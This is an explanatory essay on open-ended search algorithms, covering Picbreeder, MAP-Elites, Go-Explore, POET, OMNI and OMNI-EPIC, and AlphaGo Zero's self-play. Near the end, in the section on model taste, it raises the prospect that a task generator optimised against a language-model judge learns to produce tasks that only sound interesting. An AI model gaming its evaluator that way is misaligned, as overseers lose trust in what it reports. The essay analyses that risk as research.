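Stanley and Lehman made a general thesis of this in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. An ambitious goal lies many stepping stones away.
2. Those stepping stones usually don't resemble the goal, so nobody can pick them out in advance.
3. A score for closeness to the goal therefore throws them away.
4. It is better to keep whatever is new or interesting and build on that.

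The first three steps describe the harder maze well, but the third depends on the search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced the skull almost perfectly by aiming directly at it with gradient descent. This standard method of training neural networks repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The researchers first had to convert the Picbreeder network to a denser layout, because all three attempts on the original layout got stuck. Hillis's parasites also served a fixed goal, and they helped the search get past a plateau by changing the tests.

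The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. When rewarding closeness to the goal fails, rewarding novelty may fail too, as it mostly did in the maze without outer walls. The thesis is more plausible if it claims only that open-ended search will discover something remarkable, without specifying what.

One can object that Picbreeder did have an objective, its users' taste. Woolley and Stanley grant that some visitors arrived with a target in mind, but say that these visitors often found the site frustrating and that the community as a whole had no particular goal. That answers the objection if an objective means a fixed target. But taste was still a strong selection pressure, and it came from people who already knew what faces and butterflies look like. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people are drawn to symmetry and other regularities, which happen to be good foundations for later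 images. Picbreeder is therefore evidence for search that has no fixed target but is still guided by human taste.

*The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human visitors with Gemini 2.5, a Google model that can interpret images. On its measure of how widely an archive spreads over the space of possible pictures, the human archive scored 0.681, random choice 0.612 and the model's default version 0.614. With 1,000 agents choosing, the score rose to 0.665. The score measures variety, not quality, but it suggests that a single model's choices produced hardly more variety than random ones, and that having many choosers helped. In one long run, the top-rated images all showed drink-can lids.

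### Two networks that draw the same skull

The oversized networks from the direct search raised the question of whether the route to an image affects how a network represents it. To find out, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the Picbreeder networks for the skull, a butterfly and an apple as standard layered networks that do exactly the same computation. For each image, they then trained a second network with the same layout from random weights, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent to match the picture.

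Kumar and colleagues compared the networks' internal structure in two ways. First, they drew the output of every neuron as an image. In the Picbreeder skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the images are a patchwork with no symmetry until the final layer. Second, they changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opens the mouth and another makes an eye wink, and in the apple a single weight swings the stem. In the trained skull, every such change produced a meaningless distortion. They call the structure of the Picbreeder networks a unified factored representation and that of the trained network a fractured entangled representation.

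The difference persisted when they trained networks with more ordinary neurons. It also persisted when they changed weights in random combinations, in case testing single weights had missed some order in the trained network. But they judged all of this by eye, on three images, and did not measure how fractured a network was.

The second comparison also inherently favours Picbreeder. Visitors chose among slightly altered copies for dozens of generations, so lines of images whose copies looked good were more likely to continue, while gradient descent rewarded only the match to the finished picture. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) had already connected the structure of these networks with evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variants. Evolvability bears on whether later versions get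 better at producing improvements, because a skull whose mouth opens with one change is a better starting point than one that falls apart. But Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether later visitors found good images faster.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same defect. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils and pens but not chickens and ducks. GPT-4 could do both, which may mean it had one general method for adding or only that its training had covered more cases. The analogy is loose, because a network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from storing the skull's symmetry once. They propose training a network on many skulls to see whether order emerges, but had not tried it.

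*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions too, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. That would make the network's layout part of the explanation. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that well-organised networks are better at keeping what they have learned when they learn something new.

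Earle and colleagues also changed the weights one at a time in the network behind a skull image that Gemini had bred. The image stayed skull-like and changed fairly smoothly, unlike the skull from gradient descent, but no weight clearly controlled a mouth or an eye. Gemini had no fixed target either, so the human visitors' taste may have contributed to the order in the original Picbreeder skull, though this is a single example.

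## MAP-Elites, robots that recover from damage, and Go-Explore

Novelty search rewards a candidate for being different, however badly it performs. Quality-diversity search also rewards performance, but compares each candidate only with others that behave similarly. It aims for a collection of solutions that differ in behaviour and are each the best of their kind. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines this formally as finding, for every behaviour descriptor z, the solution x with the highest score f(x) among those whose descriptor d(x) equals z.

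### Filling a grid

The standard method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in detail. The user chooses a score and a few descriptors, then divides the range of each descriptor into intervals. This produces a grid of cells, each with room for one solution. The search then works as follows:

1. Generate some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its behaviour, keeping the best one per cell.
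2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its solution.
3. Test the copy and record its score and descriptors.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or the occupant scores lower. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the solutions are robot designs, the score is speed, and the descriptors are height (short or tall) and weight (light or heavy), which makes four cells. The search starts with robot A and produces four more designs. Coverage is the share of fillable cells that hold a solution, and the QD-score is the sum of the scores in all occupied cells.

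| Robot | Parent | Cell | Speed | Outcome | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | short, light | 3 | starts the grid | 25% | 3 |
| B | A | tall, light | 2 | fills an empty cell | 50% | 5 |
| C | B | short, light | 5 | replaces A | 50% | 7 |
| D | C | short, heavy | 4 | fills an empty cell | 75% | 11 |
| E | D | tall, light | 1 | discarded, slower than B | 75% | 11 |

Robot B is slower than its parent, but it survives because it is the only tall, light robot. Its offspring, C, is the fastest of all. A search that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded B before it could produce C.

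The QD-score depends on the grid as well as the solutions. Splitting every cell in two could nearly double the score without making any robot faster, so scores are comparable only between searches that use the same grid. Ten robots with a speed of 1 also give the same score as two with a speed of 5.

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with a plain evolutionary search that selected only for score, giving both the same number of evaluations. In one task, small neural networks had to decide whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites found better networks, even when judged only by the single best one. Mouret and Clune suspect this is because the task is deceptive. In another task, designing soft robots that move quickly in simulation, the best robots from the two methods did not differ significantly. MAP-Elites filled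 far more of the grid, but its solutions were further from the best known for their cells, because it spread the same number of evaluations over many more cells. Mouret and Clune described all these data as preliminary, and some of the soft-robot runs had not finished.

The retina experiment also provides some evidence of stepping stones. Most of the stored networks had a parent from a nearby part of the grid, but Mouret and Clune traced the full ancestry of four of them and found that the lineages passed through distant regions.

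### A robot with 13,000 gaits

A large collection of solutions is useful if circumstances change and the best one stops working. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, tested this on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Each gait consisted of 36 numbers that controlled the joints. The descriptor recorded the share of time each leg spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gave 5^6 = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites evaluated 40 million gaits in a simulation of the undamaged robot, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer. It ended with about 13,000 gaits, each the fastest found for its pattern of leg use.

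After damage, the robot searches this map with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a good option in few trials. The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates each gait's speed and the uncertainty of that estimate. The estimates start at the simulated speeds. When the robot tries a gait, the model corrects that gait's estimate using the measured speed and applies a similar correction to gaits with similar leg use. The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of μ + 0.05σ, where μ is the estimated speed and σ the uncertainty. It stops once the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed the updated model predicts for any gait.

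Suppose the map holds three gaits, with simulated speeds of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.25 metres per second, and the first two both rely on a leg that has just broken. The robot tries the first and measures 0.05. The model lowers its estimate for the second gait as well, to perhaps 0.09, but leaves the third almost unchanged. The robot tries the third, measures 0.24 and stops, without needing to identify the broken leg.

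Cully and colleagues ran 240 such experiments on the physical robot, 40 for each condition, and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. Speeds are in metres per second, and those for the new gait are medians.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
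| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The robot took a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials to recover across the four kinds of damage. Bayesian optimisation did not find working gaits when Cully and colleagues applied it directly to the 36 numbers in simulation, without the map.

This is a real held-out gain, because the search that built the map used only undamaged robots. However, the researchers did use simulated robots with missing legs to decide how widely each trial should affect the estimates for other gaits, so damage was not entirely held out. The choice of descriptor mattered less than for novelty search in the maze. Six descriptors picked at random from a list of 63 gave similar results in simulation, although all 63 were sensible measurements of walking.

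The robot can only choose from what the map contains. Cully and colleagues also tested a robot arm under 14 kinds of joint damage. The arm reached its target in every run for 12 of them, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two, which required movements outside the map. A follow-up method, Reset-free Trial and Error, also relies on a map that MAP-Elites computes in advance, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019).

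### Go-Explore and the saved game

An archive can also store places that an agent has reached. This helps in Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where random play almost never earns points. The usual remedy is intrinsic motivation, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that this fails for two reasons, which they call detachment and derailment. In detachment, an agent may leave a promising area half explored and then have no incentive to go back because the route there is no longer unfamiliar. In derailment, the agent may try to go back, but its random exploratory actions knock it off course.

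Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of states it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and groups screens that look alike at that resolution into one cell. It repeatedly picks a cell, restores the simulator to the state saved there, and takes 100 random actions. It adds any new cells to the archive, along with the route that led to each. If the agent reaches a known cell by a shorter or higher-scoring route, the new route replaces the old one. Ecoffet and colleagues liken this to MAP-Elites, except that Go-Explore extends a stored route where MAP-Elites would mutate a controller and run it again from the start.

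This phase produces a list of button presses, which may fail if the game responds even slightly differently. So a second phase uses the recorded routes to train a neural network to play. Training starts near the end of a route and moves the starting point back as the network succeeds. The games in this phase and in the final tests have "sticky actions", meaning they sometimes repeat the previous button press at random.

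Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore on eleven games that were hard to explore or on which earlier methods had scored below humans. It beat the average human score on all eleven and the previous best algorithm on ten, tying on Freeway, where both reached the maximum score. For Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, they also tried cells based on hand-chosen information, such as the room number and the character's position.

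| Player or method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Previous best algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from screen images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen cells, no restoring of saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The human world record for Montezuma's Revenge was 1.2 million.

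Uber, where the work began, had announced a first version of Go-Explore in 2018, and Irpan (2018) objected on the same day. The score of two million relied on hand-chosen information, and the tests did not use sticky actions, although the rival method's tests did. His main objection was to the saved states, because few environments outside a simulator allow an agent to return directly to an earlier moment. He also doubted that one could always solve a predictable version of a task first and make the solution robust later. In his example, an archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. The tiny one is the better target in a simulator without wind. In strong wind it is almost impossible to hit, but the archer would still be trained to hit it in the second phase.

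The full paper addressed the scoring complaint by using sticky actions. It also introduced the version in the last row of the table, in which a trained network has to play its way back to a stored cell. This is close to what Irpan had asked for, except that the cells are still chosen by hand. Its score on Montezuma's Revenge is about an eighteenth of the score achieved by restoring saved states, so the saved states probably account for much of the headline result. But this version's scores were still rising when training ended, so the comparison is unfair to it.

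In this version, what the agent learned also made further discoveries easier, at least within one game. After each return to a cell, the agent chose at random whether to explore with random actions or with the network. The network's advantage grew during training, and by the end it was discovering over four times as many new cells as random actions were.

Researchers still use these games, and many still restore saved states. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, report the best results so far on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and a third game, Venture, among methods without game-specific knowledge. Their search runs a group of copies of the game, each taking a few random actions at a time. Copies in which the character dies restart from the surviving copy with the highest score or, in a tie, the one in the least familiar state. If every copy dies,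 the group goes back to earlier checkpoints. The search uses no cells and deletes checkpoints with no surviving descendants. This suggests that restoring states may matter more than keeping a large archive, though the method differs from Go-Explore in several other ways.

Methods that never restore a state have made less progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most intrinsic-motivation methods fail to score at all on Montezuma's Revenge, and presents its own method's "non-trivial" results within 20 million steps as a success. *TopoExplore* (2026) still uses Go-Explore's hand-chosen cells, which it reads from the game's memory. Robotics researchers have adopted saved states for training in simulation. In *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), eight coding agents work on a task for a two-armed robot and can return to a checkpoint to retry one stage without repeating the earlier ones. They share a memory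 of the code that worked, so when one agent solves a stage, the others can start from its solution.

### When the grid is full

A fixed grid limits how long any of these searches can keep producing something new. Cully and colleagues stopped building their map when new gaits were rarely good enough to enter it. By then, about 83% of the cells were full, and some of the rest may have been physically impossible. Further search could only make small improvements to the kinds of gait already in the map. With hand-chosen cells, Go-Explore found all 255 rooms of Pitfall. In Montezuma's Revenge, the exploration phase had already completed the game, so when Ecoffet and colleagues removed the time limit, one agent often passed 40 million points with nothing new to discover.

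Mouret and Clune acknowledge that MAP-Elites by definition cannot be open-ended, because it never adds kinds of cell that weren't in the original grid. Filling one cell doesn't create another, so MAP-Elites fails Soros and Stanley's condition that new individuals must create new opportunities for others.

In *Dominated Novelty Search*, Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025) point out that grids work badly when the range of possible behaviours is unbounded, has gaps or has many dimensions. They propose a form of local competition that needs no grid, and so no fixed number of cells, but lifting that limit is not enough. If the descriptor is still a robot's final position, the search may get lost, as novelty search did in the maze without outer walls.

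A more promising option is to let the descriptors change. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) describes AURORA, which trains a neural network to compress the sensor data from solutions found so far into a few numbers and uses those as the descriptor. *AutoQD* (2025) alternates between searching and refining its automatically generated descriptors, and reports diverse, high-performing controllers without hand-made descriptors. For example, a search for walking robots might begin with descriptors that capture only stride length. If some robots start to jump, an updated descriptor might also capture height, and two robots that had competed for one place could both survive. But a network that learns to compress data tends to record whatever varies most, so if the robots' flailing varies more than their useful movements, the search may collect different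 kinds of flailing.

Adding kinds also takes computing time. The six-legged robot's map took about 3,000 evaluations for each gait it kept. If the total number of evaluations is fixed, doubling the number of kinds halves the evaluations available for each. The same trade-off left MAP-Elites with weaker solutions per cell in the soft-robot test. Parallel computing shortens the run time but doesn't remove this trade-off. *Scaling Policy Gradient Quality-Diversity with Massive Parallelization via Behavioral Variations* (2025) cites a finding that MAP-Elites can run up to about 100 times faster in parallel, with stable performance, for the same number of evaluations.

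Many recent systems therefore use a small fixed grid with hand-chosen axes. *DEI* (2026) evolves Core War programs on a grid whose two axes are the share of memory a program touches and the program's length multiplied by how long it survives. It tests the quality of its results against a fixed set of human-written programs that the search does not use for selection. AlphaEvolve and other systems also keep archives of programs. Rainbow Teaming (2024), cited in *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025), generates diverse adversarial prompts for testing language models.

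A language model can also judge what counts as new. In *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024), a foundation model reads descriptions of the stored states, picks the most promising one to return to, and chooses the actions to try from there. It then decides whether each new state is "interestingly new" and belongs in the archive. This replaces Go-Explore's hand-written rules for choosing cells, and nobody has to list the possible kinds of state in advance. But the search depends on the model's judgement of what is interesting, as it did when Gemini made the selections in Picbreeder.

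## POET: evolving obstacle courses together with the walkers that cross them

MAP-Elites and Go-Explore search for many solutions to a problem that people have set. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that also invents the problems. POET keeps a population of pairs, each with an obstacle course and a small neural network that steers a two-legged walker across it. Courses and walkers evolve together, as Hillis's parasites and sorting networks did, but a course only has to be about the right difficulty for the walkers and isn't rewarded for defeating them.

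### The loop

The simulated world is two-dimensional. The walker has motors in its hips and knees and senses the ground ahead with ten rangefinders. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A short list of numbers describes each course: the widths of the gaps, the heights of the stumps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. A walker solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

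A run starts with one flat course and an untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

1. *Make new courses.* A course can become a parent once its own walker scores at least 200 on it. POET changes the parent's numbers slightly and tries the parent's walker on the result. It keeps the new course only if that walker scores between 50 and 300. Among the courses that pass, it favours those whose numbers differ most from all earlier courses. When the population is full, the oldest courses move to an archive.
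2. *Train the walkers.* Each walker practises on its own course. The training method, called evolution strategies, tries 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts its weights towards the copies that scored well.
3. *Try transfers.* At regular intervals, POET tests the walkers on one another's courses, both as they are and after one training step. If a visitor outscores the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

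The minimal criterion is a score between 50 and 300. Suppose a parent's walker scores 20, 120, 250 and 320 on four new courses. POET rejects the first as too hard and the last as too easy. It keeps the third even though the walker may already solve it, so the upper limit excludes only very easy courses. It also keeps the second, on the assumption that the walker can learn to solve it with training. An earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, accepted a new maze only if some current solver could already get through it, and Wang and colleagues point out that its mazes could therefore become harder only by drift. POET's criterion also guards against disengagement, because courses that no walker can make progress on never enter the population.

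### A walker that learned to stand up

In one run, the walker on a flat course learned to move forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a child of this course with small stumps and put a copy of the crouching walker on it. The copy kept stumbling over the stumps, but after several hundred more iterations it had learned to stand up and jump over them. At iteration 1,175, POET tried the copy on the flat course, where it outscored the resident walker and replaced it. It then developed a faster gait that used less energy.

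To test whether the crouching walker would have learned to stand on its own, Wang and colleagues trained it for 3,000 iterations on the flat course with transfers switched off. It never stood up, and scored 309. The standing gait scored 349 with the same amount of computing. Both scores are well above the 230 needed to solve the course, so the transfer improved a solution that already worked. But the stumps were still a stepping stone, since training on that harder course led to a standing gait that more practice on the flat course didn't produce.

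Transfers mattered more on difficult terrain. Wang and colleagues classed a course as extremely challenging if it had stumps up to at least 2.4 units high, gaps up to at least 6 units wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. These thresholds are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in a standard benchmark for the same walker. All three ordinary runs produced and solved some extremely challenging courses, but three runs without transfers solved none.

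### Direct training and hand-built curricula

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a walker could learn POET's courses without POET. They trained new walkers directly on each of five difficult courses that POET had solved, using the same training method. The best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6. The walkers typically moved forward to the first serious obstacle and stopped, because that avoids the penalty for falling. The score is therefore deceptive in the same way as distance to the exit in Lehman and Stanley's maze.

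A stronger alternative is a curriculum, a sequence of gradually harder courses. In this comparison, a walker started on flat ground and moved to the next course each time it scored 200. The obstacles grew in small random steps towards those of the target course. The curriculum often succeeded on courses that met only one of the three conditions, but it failed on those that met two or three.

POET has an advantage in both comparisons because every target was a course it had already solved. This excluded any course that POET had failed to solve but direct training could have. Picbreeder had the same advantage over the direct search for its skull. The computing budgets also favour POET somewhat. The curriculum received as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors, but POET was also training walkers on up to 19 other courses, any of which might have supplied a useful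 transfer. However, more training might not have helped walkers that had frozen in front of a gap. Wang and colleagues accept that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance.

### Enhanced POET

POET's measure of novelty compares the numbers that describe two courses, so it would need redesigning for any other kind of world. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a measure based on how the walkers perform. Two courses are different if the walkers rank differently on them. The system tests every current and archived walker on each course, clips very high and very low scores, and converts the scores into ranks spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The difference between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks.

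Take three walkers, A, B and C, and three courses:

| Course | Scores of A, B, C | Ranks of A, B, C | Distance from the flat course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 280, 250, 150 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0 |
| Gentle hills | 240, 200, 90 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0 |
| High stumps | 70, 110, 200 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The hills look different from flat ground, but the same walkers do best on both, so the hills don't count as new. The order reverses on the stumps, perhaps because C lifts its legs high, which wastes energy on the flat. The calculation doesn't refer to stumps or hills, so it would work just as well for mazes or driving. However, it can only detect differences that affect existing walkers, and ranking treats a one-point lead the same as a hundred-point lead. On the original type of course, the new measure needed 82.4% more computation than the hand-made one to reach the same variety and difficulty.

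A second change offset some of that added computation. In the original version, 50% of attempts to replace a resident walker succeeded, many of them probably by luck. Enhanced POET requires a visiting walker to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a training step. This lowered the replacement rate to 22% and reached the same difficulty with about 80% of the computation.

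The third change was a richer course generator, a small network of the same kind that generates images on Picbreeder. Here the network takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. Early networks produce flat or sloping ground. As NEAT enlarges the networks, the landscapes become more intricate, with no limit in principle on their detail.

To compare the two versions, Wang and colleagues introduced a measure called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every walker the run had produced so far, and if some walker eventually solved it. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it rose almost in a straight line, slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations, and was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000. Each of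 these runs took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or about 216,000 core-hours. The runs in the 2019 paper lasted 25,200 iterations and took about 10 days on 256 cores, or about 61,000 core-hours.

The count's weakness is that it depends on what the walkers cannot do. When Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from the first 80 courses of one run on all 80, most did well only on their own course or a few others. They had limited success even on courses older than their own. If walkers are this specialised, a course can count as novel because no walker generalises to it, even if a person would see little new in it. The results also don't show walkers getting better at unfamiliar courses.

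POET also did not become better at improving. Its rules for changing courses and training walkers stayed the same throughout, and the count never accelerated. It did accumulate a stock of walkers, which seems to have made later courses solvable. In a new set of comparisons on 15 courses, direct training with either evolution strategies or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded on early courses but solved none of the late ones. A curriculum that gradually raised the terrain from flat to full height also did much worse than POET on the late courses.

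### What the generator can't draw

Wang and colleagues attribute the original version's plateau to its course description, which allowed only a few types of obstacle. That is plausible, but the comparison changed the generator, the novelty measure and the transfer rule at once, so it can't separate their effects. They say the later slowdown happened because harder courses take longer to solve, but they show no data for this. They also expect Enhanced POET to eventually run out of new landscapes that this walker can physically cross.

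The new generator can draw any landscape, but it can't add other things, such as a door, a ball or a second walker, and the task is always to get to the other end. People set these limits before the run began. Loosening them creates a new problem, because most of the additional tasks are pointless. For example, a kitchen robot could spend forever learning to arrange the cutlery in slightly different ways.

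### OMNI: a language model as the judge

A common way to choose which tasks an agent practices is by learning progress, the recent change in its success rate on each task. A task whose success rate just rose from 20% to 40% gets more practice, while one stuck at 0% or 100% gets little. Other methods use regret, roughly the gap between the agent's result and the best known one. But learning progress doesn't distinguish a useful new skill from a trivial variation, since an agent can make progress on both.

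*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), short for open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness, therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. The model receives a description of the world and a list of the tasks that the agent already does well, then predicts which of the others a person would find interesting to learn next. If it labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies the task's chance of selection by 0.001.

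Zhang and colleagues first tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 sequences of instructions. In a third test, set in a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, GPT-4 invented the tasks during training and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

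| Tasks | Success rate required | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring (105) | 20% | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only (15) | 20% | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 20% | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen, tasks invented during training | 60% | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Zhang and colleagues decided in advance which tasks in Crafter were boring, so the language model only had to identify obvious repetition. It did this almost as well as a judge that was given the answers. More surprisingly, the agents trained with OMNI also learned more tasks even when the count included the boring ones. Learning to collect wood presumably helps an agent collect five pieces, so skipping the repetitive tasks did little harm.

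The kitchen result looks the most impressive but is the hardest to interpret. The two rival methods drew random tasks with up to ten stages, most of them far too hard. GPT-4 chose tasks that were both interesting and learnable, and suitable difficulty alone might explain much of the gap. The count also included only tasks that came up during training, so it doesn't measure improvement on tasks outside training.

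### OMNI-EPIC: environments written as code

In OMNI, the world itself stayed fixed. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the environments too, as Python code for a physics simulator. The code sets out the objects, how they move, what earns a reward and when an attempt ends. The system works as follows:

1. It picks a random task from its archive, retrieves similar ones, including failures, and asks a language model for a new task that is interesting and learnable.
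2. A language model writes the code and gets up to five attempts to fix any errors.
3. A second judge compares the task with its nearest relatives in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. A simulated robot trains on the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar task already solved.
5. Another piece of generated code checks for success. After a failure, the system revises the task and tries again a limited number of times, then archives it as failed.

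In one run, the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. When the robot failed an obstacle course, the system made an easier version with fewer obstacles. Of the 23 tasks in this run, the robot learned 16 and failed 6, and the judge rejected one. The automatic success check is fairly unreliable, agreeing with people's judgements only 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants.

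Because training is slow, Faldor and colleagues also ran the system for 200 iterations while assuming that the robot would master every task. Starting from three tasks without moving objects, the system generated tasks involving ball games, deliveries, moving platforms, and buttons and levers. The run shows what the generator can propose, but it doesn't test whether a robot could learn these tasks.

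The researchers compared the full system with a version that had no archive and another that had neither the judge nor the request for interesting tasks. To measure variety, they converted each task's description and code into numbers that represent its meaning, reduced these to two dimensions, and counted how many cells of a grid the tasks occupied. The full system covered significantly more cells than either alternative. But each version was run only three times, and even if two versions were equally good, all three runs of the full system would beat all three of the other's by chance one time in 20.

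They also extended ANNECS with a requirement that a foundation model find the task interesting compared with those already solved. Over five runs with training, the full system scored significantly higher than the alternatives, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. Part of this advantage was built in, because the score depends on what the judge selects for and one of the alternatives had no judge. The comparison with the version without an archive is fairer, but a language model that can't see its earlier ideas will probably repeat them, so the archive may help by preventing duplicates as well as supplying stepping stones.

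Faldor and colleagues call the rising count a "new high watermark" for open-ended algorithms. The tasks are more varied than POET's landscapes, but a training run of a couple of dozen tasks is too short to show whether novelty would continue, since the original version of POET seemed to work well for 20,000 iterations before it stalled.

### Whose taste?

A language model learned what is interesting from human writing, so it may favour tasks that resemble familiar games and reject an odd one that would have led to further discoveries. Using it to judge tasks could narrow the search in the way that abandoning objectives was meant to avoid.

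Faldor and colleagues can't rule out that their system reproduces environments from its training data. They argue that such environments would still be useful, which seems right if the aim is to train a capable robot, since a familiar task can still teach it something. They also searched online for matching environments and found none. This rules out copying, but the system's ideas may still be conventional. Most people who have played video games would recognise the idea of a robot delivering a parcel across moving platforms, even if that exact environment is new. Faldor and colleagues also suggest that a growing archive of discoveries could push the model beyond what people have written, but they don't test this.

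The better defence of using a model to judge tasks is that the alternatives are worse. Hand-written measures of novelty also have blind spots, which is why novelty search mostly failed in the maze without outer walls. But a single model may select too narrowly, as Gemini seemed to when it replaced Picbreeder's users. Researchers could test the model by training some agents on a sample of the tasks it rejects and checking whether those agents later learn things that other agents can't.

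Zhang and colleagues also expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it. A task generator trained to score well with the judge, for example, might learn to produce tasks that only sound interesting. They propose correcting the judge with regular human feedback, which would help but would make the system depend on people again.

### Generated worlds and held-out gain

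POET and OMNI-EPIC both train specialists, one for each environment. Faldor and colleagues say they provide no evidence of generalisation across tasks, and suggest training a single agent on all the environments instead.

*EnvDreamer* (2026) does report that training in generated worlds improves held-out performance. It uses language models to produce 20,000 interactive 3D environments with tasks that a program can check. Agents pretrained on them did better on every navigation, rearrangement and manipulation benchmark tested than agents pretrained on ProcTHOR-10K, an earlier collection of generated homes. They also transferred well to new settings without further training, and results kept improving as the number of environments grew. These results suggest that variety helps, but because the dataset was fixed, they don't show whether inventing each new world in response to what the agent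 can already do would also help.

Other projects from 2026 pursue that idea. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) generates environments to suit a navigation agent's current policy, and *SimWorld Studio* (2026) builds environments with a coding agent that itself evolves. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026) has a similar aim. The most informative test of such systems would compare their agents with agents trained on a fixed collection of the same number of environments, using worlds from neither source. If the adaptively trained agents did better, the gain would come from adapting the environments to the agent and not just from the number of environments.

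## From self-play in games to XLand

In a two-player game, the opponent makes up most of the environment. An agent that trains by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of itself, therefore faces an environment that gets harder as it improves, without anyone designing the added difficulty. This is co-evolution in which host and parasite are the same program. Self-play also prevents one kind of disengagement, because a player wins about half its games against an exact copy, so it always has both wins and losses to learn from.

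### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way, starting from random play and given only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop built around one neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A tree search guided by the network then explores 1,600 continuations and produces its own move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves. The program plays whole games against itself with the search choosing every move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

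(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the sum runs over the possible moves. The first term pulls v towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the loop repeats.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A second version, with a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, a similar program that, unlike AlphaGo Zero, used human games, by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues saw none of the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect.

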